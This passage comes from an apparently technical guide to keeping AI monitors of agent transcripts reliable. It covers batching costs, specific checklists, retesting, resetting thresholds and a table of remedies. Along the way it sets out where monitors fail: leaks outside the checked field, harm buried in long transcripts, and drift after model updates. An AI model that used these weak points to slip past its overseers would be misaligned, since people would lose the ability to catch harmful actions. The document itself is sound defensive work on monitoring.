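With 2,000 tokens of instructions, comments of 100 tokens and c = 0.1, a single call costs as much as 300 new tokens, and an item in a batch of 25 costs as much as 180. For transcripts of 50,000 tokens, the costs are 50,200 and 50,080, so batching whole transcripts saves almost nothing. Batching saves more when a monitor judges individual actions that all depend on the same long history, because each separate call must include that history. Providers cache only text above a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model.

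### Specific checklists

A checklist replaces a general instruction to look for harm with specific questions, such as whether the agent changed access rights without permission. In *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts*, agents passed ten out of ten runs with a detailed checklist and five out of ten with a general self-check, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). But with only ten runs, the true pass rate with the checklist could be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). The agents were also checking their own reports against known requirements, which is easier than finding an unknown harm in someone else's work.

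Most vigilance experiments have no equivalent of a checklist, because the observers already know exactly what to look for. For an AI monitor, the extra tokens cost very little, but people have to write the checklist and keep it up to date. A checklist can also narrow the monitor's attention. Xu's monitors missed nearly every leak outside the one field they were told to check, so a checklist needs a final, open-ended question about anything else that looks harmful.

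Each question can also add false alarms. If each of 24 questions wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts, and the errors are independent, the whole checklist wrongly flags 2.4% of them.

### Retesting and new thresholds

To detect changes in a monitor, which the remedies for long transcripts don't reveal, a developer has to test it repeatedly on a fixed set of transcripts and on new examples from the agents' current work. These tests need to run on a regular schedule, rather than only when a provider announces a new model, because the software or hardware that runs the model can also change without an announcement. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) explains that many of the settings that make a text classifier run faster also threaten its consistency, so keeping its predictions consistent can make it slower or less accurate.

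If the scores have shifted, the developer can set a new threshold using recent harmless transcripts. With 10,000 transcripts, an estimated false-alarm rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Resetting the threshold this way is similar to correcting the DiagnosUs users' probabilities.

Resetting a probe's threshold cannot recover detection lost to reduced sensitivity. One update that Shire and Kim studied halved a probe's detection rate. By the signal detection formula, resetting that probe's threshold to return false alarms to 1% would bring detection back to about 72%, close to the original 73.8%. For the probe whose false alarms rose to 15%, returning to the same 1% rate would leave detection at about 31%, below the original 39.6%, because the update had also reduced the probe's sensitivity. Recovering the rest would require a new probe.

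### Which remedy fits which decline

| What the tests show | Remedy to try | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious harm goes unnoticed in long transcripts | Reminders, or checks at several points | Repeated checks need more computing |
| Subtle but brief harm goes unnoticed in long transcripts | Windows, with a second check of flagged ones | More false alarms |
| The monitor fails to connect distant events | A ledger | The ledger may leave out the decisive fact |
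| Verdicts depend on the other items in the context | One item per call | Expensive if the items share a long history |
| Detection is poor even in short transcripts | A checklist | It may miss harms that it doesn't list |
| Scores shift but sensitivity is stable | A new threshold | It needs many recent harmless transcripts |
| Detection falls on new kinds of work | New test cases, then new instructions or training | People have to find or write the cases |

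A monitor may need more than one of these remedies. A developer who plans to split transcripts into windows should improve the instructions first, because each window is another chance for a false alarm. If better instructions cut false alarms from 1% to 0.2% per window, a monitor using 16 windows would flag about 3% of harmless transcripts instead of 15%.
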